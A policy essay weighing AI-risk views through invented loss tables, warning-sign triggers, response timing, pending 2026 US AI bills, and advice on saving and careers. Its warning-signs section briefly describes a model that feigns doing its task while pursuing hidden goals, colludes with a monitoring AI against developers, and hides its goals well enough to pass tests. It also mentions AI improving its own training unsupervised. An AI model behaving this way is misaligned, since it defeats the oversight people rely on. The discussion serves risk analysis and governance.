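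This is a good argument for MacAskill and Assadi's proposal that major treaties on digital rights and space resources should expire unless governments renew them. They also suggest a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and limits on computing power that would give people more time to think before AGI. To improve the decisions that do become permanent, they would spread power over AGI among several countries and companies, and encourage wide moral debate beforehand.

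Trajectory changes can matter more than raising the chance of survival, even when survival is far from certain. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then use 30% of its resources well, and that the value of the future is proportional to the share used well. Raising the chance of survival to 90% adds 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03, to expected value. Raising the share used well to 35% adds 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. Which improvement to fund then depends on how much each one costs.

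The strongest objection to MacAskill and Assadi would be that only extinction has permanent effects. Dictatorships fall and values change, so a 5% loss wouldn't last for billions of years. They answer that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and that a short-lived regime could become permanent in stages. A dictator who holds power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and reach AGI within those twenty. Even if the objection were right, it wouldn't support Maxipok, because if only extinction lasted, and AIs that replaced people counted as our successors, there would be no long-term reason to work on alignment.

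*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines a "grand challenge" as any development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the gap between extinction and the best civilisation. A technology that let a regime permanently seize 1% of all resources could count, even though it wouldn't be considered an existential catastrophe. The paper argues that people can't leave all such challenges to a future aligned superintelligence, because some will arrive before it does and some chances to act will be gone by then.

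Goldstein and Salib object to the most ambitious version of postponement, a "long reflection" in which society spends centuries working out what is good before it does anything irreversible. If the economy grew 3% a year, it would be about 370 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to reflect before such a change would have to prevent that growth, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement.

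They add that aiming for a near-perfect future can justify bad gambles. In their example, a small group of well-meaning people could seize power. This would have a 20% chance of achieving 50% of the best possible value and would otherwise achieve nothing, so it would achieve 10% on average, while ordinary markets and democracy would reliably achieve 45%. They chose these numbers for the example, and the numbers aren't evidence about real coups. The objection is also weaker against a narrow delay. A 30-year ban on claiming other star systems would barely affect today's economy, but a 200-year halt to growth would need a very powerful enforcer, which might become permanent.

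### A table of losses

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can solve the problem by choosing policies midway between the two views, because some policies reduce one danger but increase the other. They also reject the usual way of handling uncertainty, which is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the harm it would cause. Nobody has a record of similar events from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and estimates vary by orders of magnitude.

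The method can still help people who disagree about the probability if the same policy is best for most of them. The losses below are invented, on a scale from 0 (the best result available) to 100 (the loss of everything).

| Policy | Loss in a persistent world | Loss in an unstable world |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 2 | 60 |
| Staged policy with triggers | 6 | 25 |
| Drastic restriction | 20 | 10 |

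A staged policy starts with mild measures and prepares stronger ones to take effect if agreed warning signs appear. If those signs never appear, it loses more than resilience alone. Drastic restriction loses 20 in a persistent world because it delays cures and concentrates power, and it still loses 10 in an unstable world because it might fail.

If *p* is the chance that the world is unstable, the expected losses are 2 + 58*p* for resilience alone, 6 + 19*p* for the staged policy and 20 − 10*p* for drastic restriction. The staged policy has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 10% and 48%. Resilience alone is best below that range, and drastic restriction is best above it. Someone who gives instability a 15% chance and someone who gives it 45% can therefore support the same policy.

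The range moves a great deal when a single loss changes.

| Change to the table | Staged policy is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| None | 10% and 48% |
| Staged policy loses 3, not 6, in a persistent world | 3% and 53% |
| Drastic restriction loses 40, not 20, in a persistent world | 10% and 69% |
| Staged policy loses 40, not 25, in an unstable world | 17% and 32% |
| Resilience only loses 30, not 60, in an unstable world | 44% and 48% |

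The last row is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If resilience works fairly well even in an unstable world, stages and triggers add little, and resilience alone is best up to a 44% chance of instability. They also think non-proliferation could make catastrophe more likely. If drastic restriction lost 30 instead of 10 in an unstable world, it would not be the best choice at any probability.

Someone who won't estimate *p* can still compare each policy with the best one for each world. Resilience alone could be up to 50 points worse than the best choice, drastic restriction up to 18 and the staged policy up to 15. This comparison slightly favours the staged policy, but it still relies on the invented losses.

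The table also shows the value of better information. At a 30% chance of instability, the staged policy has an expected loss of 11.7. If a government knew which world it was in, it would choose resilience in the stable one and drastic restriction in the unstable one, and the average loss would fall to 4.4. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They recommend better monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails, and joint research by people with opposing views.

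### Measures that help either way

Some policies are useful under either view. Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" measures that they expect to help whatever happens with AI, including protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and stronger protection for a free press. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds stocks of protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air. These would help in a natural pandemic even if AI were never used to design a virus.

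Better methods for controlling AI would also help under either view. A government that expects slow change still needs reliable systems before it lets AI assess taxes or benefits, and one that expects a takeover needs them much more. The Windows on Theory essay also proposes giving courts, legislatures and journalists access to strong AI, because the executive branch has adopted the technology faster than the bodies that are supposed to check it. An AI auditor could read large numbers of classified documents, report only what the law allows and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human auditor.

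There is some political agreement on these measures. A September letter to US Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for compulsory independent audits of advanced AI. The signatories include AI safety organisations, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

Other measures have risks that are easy to miss. Publishing models for anyone to download spreads power and helps independent researchers, but if AI becomes hard to control, nobody will be able to recall a dangerous model once it is published. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor put the promotion of open models in a separate group of measures. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Surveillance could expose people planning a biological attack or a coup, but it could also help a government find its critics.

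### Warning signs that could move a plan forward

A government that wants to be ready to change course has to decide in advance what would make it do so. Makrehchi proposes five tests for telling ordinary progress from a break with the past, and a government could use each one as a trigger.

| What to watch | Sign of ordinary change | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of AI performance | Simple trends keep working | They fail abruptly in many fields |
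| Self-improvement | People oversee each advance | AI materially improves its own training without oversight |
| Control of harm | Audits and incident reports reduce it | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Limits on resources | Chips, energy and data still hold AI back | Those limits disappear |
| Jobs, schools and law | They adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

These triggers are too vague to put in a law. A usable trigger needs a number, someone to measure it and an action that follows. For example, if independent testers found that AI was doing research at a leading company without human oversight, the company might have to stop using AI for research until the testers had checked the new models.

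The Windows on Theory essay suggests rising misalignment as another warning sign. It considers a continuous process in which AI systems help build their successors and the level of misalignment follows a differential equation. The writer doubts that this level would stay exactly constant, so it should either grow or shrink as systems become more capable. Testers could measure it in each new model, and a steady rise would be a reason to stop.

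A change in how models fail would be even more serious. According to the essay, current models usually fail in ways related to their task, such as following an instruction literally but missing its point. A model that pretended to do its task while pursuing an unrelated goal would be far more dangerous. Developers could no longer rely on one AI to monitor another, because the two might cooperate against them. But a model that hid its goals well enough would also pass the test.

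A plan should also include triggers for relaxing restrictions. Officials who gain emergency powers have reasons to keep them, and companies that hold licences may lobby against new competitors. A restriction could therefore end automatically after a year unless independent testers found that the danger remained. Without such a rule, a plan with several stages can only get stricter, and restrictions imposed after a false alarm can become permanent.

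### When change outruns the trigger

A staged policy fails if AI becomes dangerous before the government has responded. Suppose AI capability, by some measure, doubles at a steady rate and becomes dangerous at a known level. The trigger for the response has to be well below that level, because capability keeps growing while the government acts. The table shows how high the trigger can be, as a percentage of the dangerous level.

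| Capability doubles every | Response takes 18 months | Response takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 50% | 96% |
| 6 months | 13% | 89% |
| 3 months | 1.6% | 79% |

If AI capability doubles every three months and a government takes 18 months to respond, the government would have to act when capability was about a sixtieth of the dangerous level. AI might look quite ordinary at that point, and a trigger set that low would also go off in many scenarios where there was no danger ahead. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it would in an intelligence explosion, even this trigger would be too late.

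Shortening the response time is therefore better than lowering the threshold that triggers it. A legislature can pass the emergency law in advance, hire the inspectors and practise the shutdown, so that only the final decision remains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a "pacing problem", in which technology develops faster than the rules that govern it, and warns that existing institutions may not be competent to handle much faster change.

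Rough measurements are a problem even when the response is quick. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If the trigger were 2, some methods would set it off and others would not, and the company would have an incentive to prefer the lower reading. Someone outside the company should therefore take the measurement.

If triggers usually fail, the staged policy's loss in an unstable world rises from 25 towards 60, the loss under resilience alone. Once that loss passes about 49, the staged policy isn't the best choice at any probability. Resilience is then the better choice if the chance of instability is below 26%, and drastic restriction is better if it is above. The possibility that triggers fail is the most serious argument for acting drastically before there is clear evidence, and it depends on how fast the change would be.

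### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

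SAFE comes closest to a staged policy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could also halt a model in an emergency.

Hashim and colleagues say the emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, so on that forecast the limits on capability growth would come too late. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, 18 months is a reasonable time to write careful rules. Congress could reduce the harm from relying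 on the wrong forecast by starting only the measures aimed at automated research earlier.

The wording of a trigger matters as much as its timing. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording fits a cyberattack or an escaped system but not gradual disempowerment, in which no single model poses an immediate danger. A law against gradual disempowerment would need to track slower changes, such as how many government decisions officials make without AI.

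Other drafts use different thresholds. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version of FRONTIER set duties by the developer's size. Size is easy to measure, but a small company with a much more efficient method could build a dangerous model under lighter rules. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says that a draft Anthropic circulated uses expected harm instead, and would apply only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. That limits government power to serious cases, but somebody has to predict the harm, and the company could dispute the prediction.

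Tom's Hardware adds that the draft would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Relying on one regulator also leaves no backup if it fails, which should worry supporters of resilience as much as supporters of control.

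### Saving and careers

Most people have little influence over the outcome, but they still have to decide how much to save and what work to train for. The risk of extinction is only a weak reason to stop saving. A 20% chance that money will be useless in 30 years, because everyone is dead or everything is nearly free, is equivalent to lowering the yearly return on savings by about 0.7 percentage points. Savings would matter as usual if the world stayed much as it is now, and far more if machines did most of the work and governments failed to share the proceeds. It therefore makes sense to keep saving, to hold a broad mix of investments that includes companies likely to gain from automation, and to avoid debts that could be repaid only in a boom.

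Careers call for more flexibility, because long and expensive training makes sense only if the job is likely to exist at the end of it. Makrehchi expects AI to make routine drafting and analysis cheap, while work that depends on trust, taste and detailed knowledge of a situation stays scarce. Goldstein and Salib note that people may prefer to get some services from a human, and that this preference may grow as they get richer. Under the persistence view, a nurse or trial lawyer who learns to use AI well is in a fairly good position. Someone who takes the instability view seriously and is suited to safety research or public policy has a reason to move into that field soon, because work done before the turning point could matter much more than the same work ten years later.
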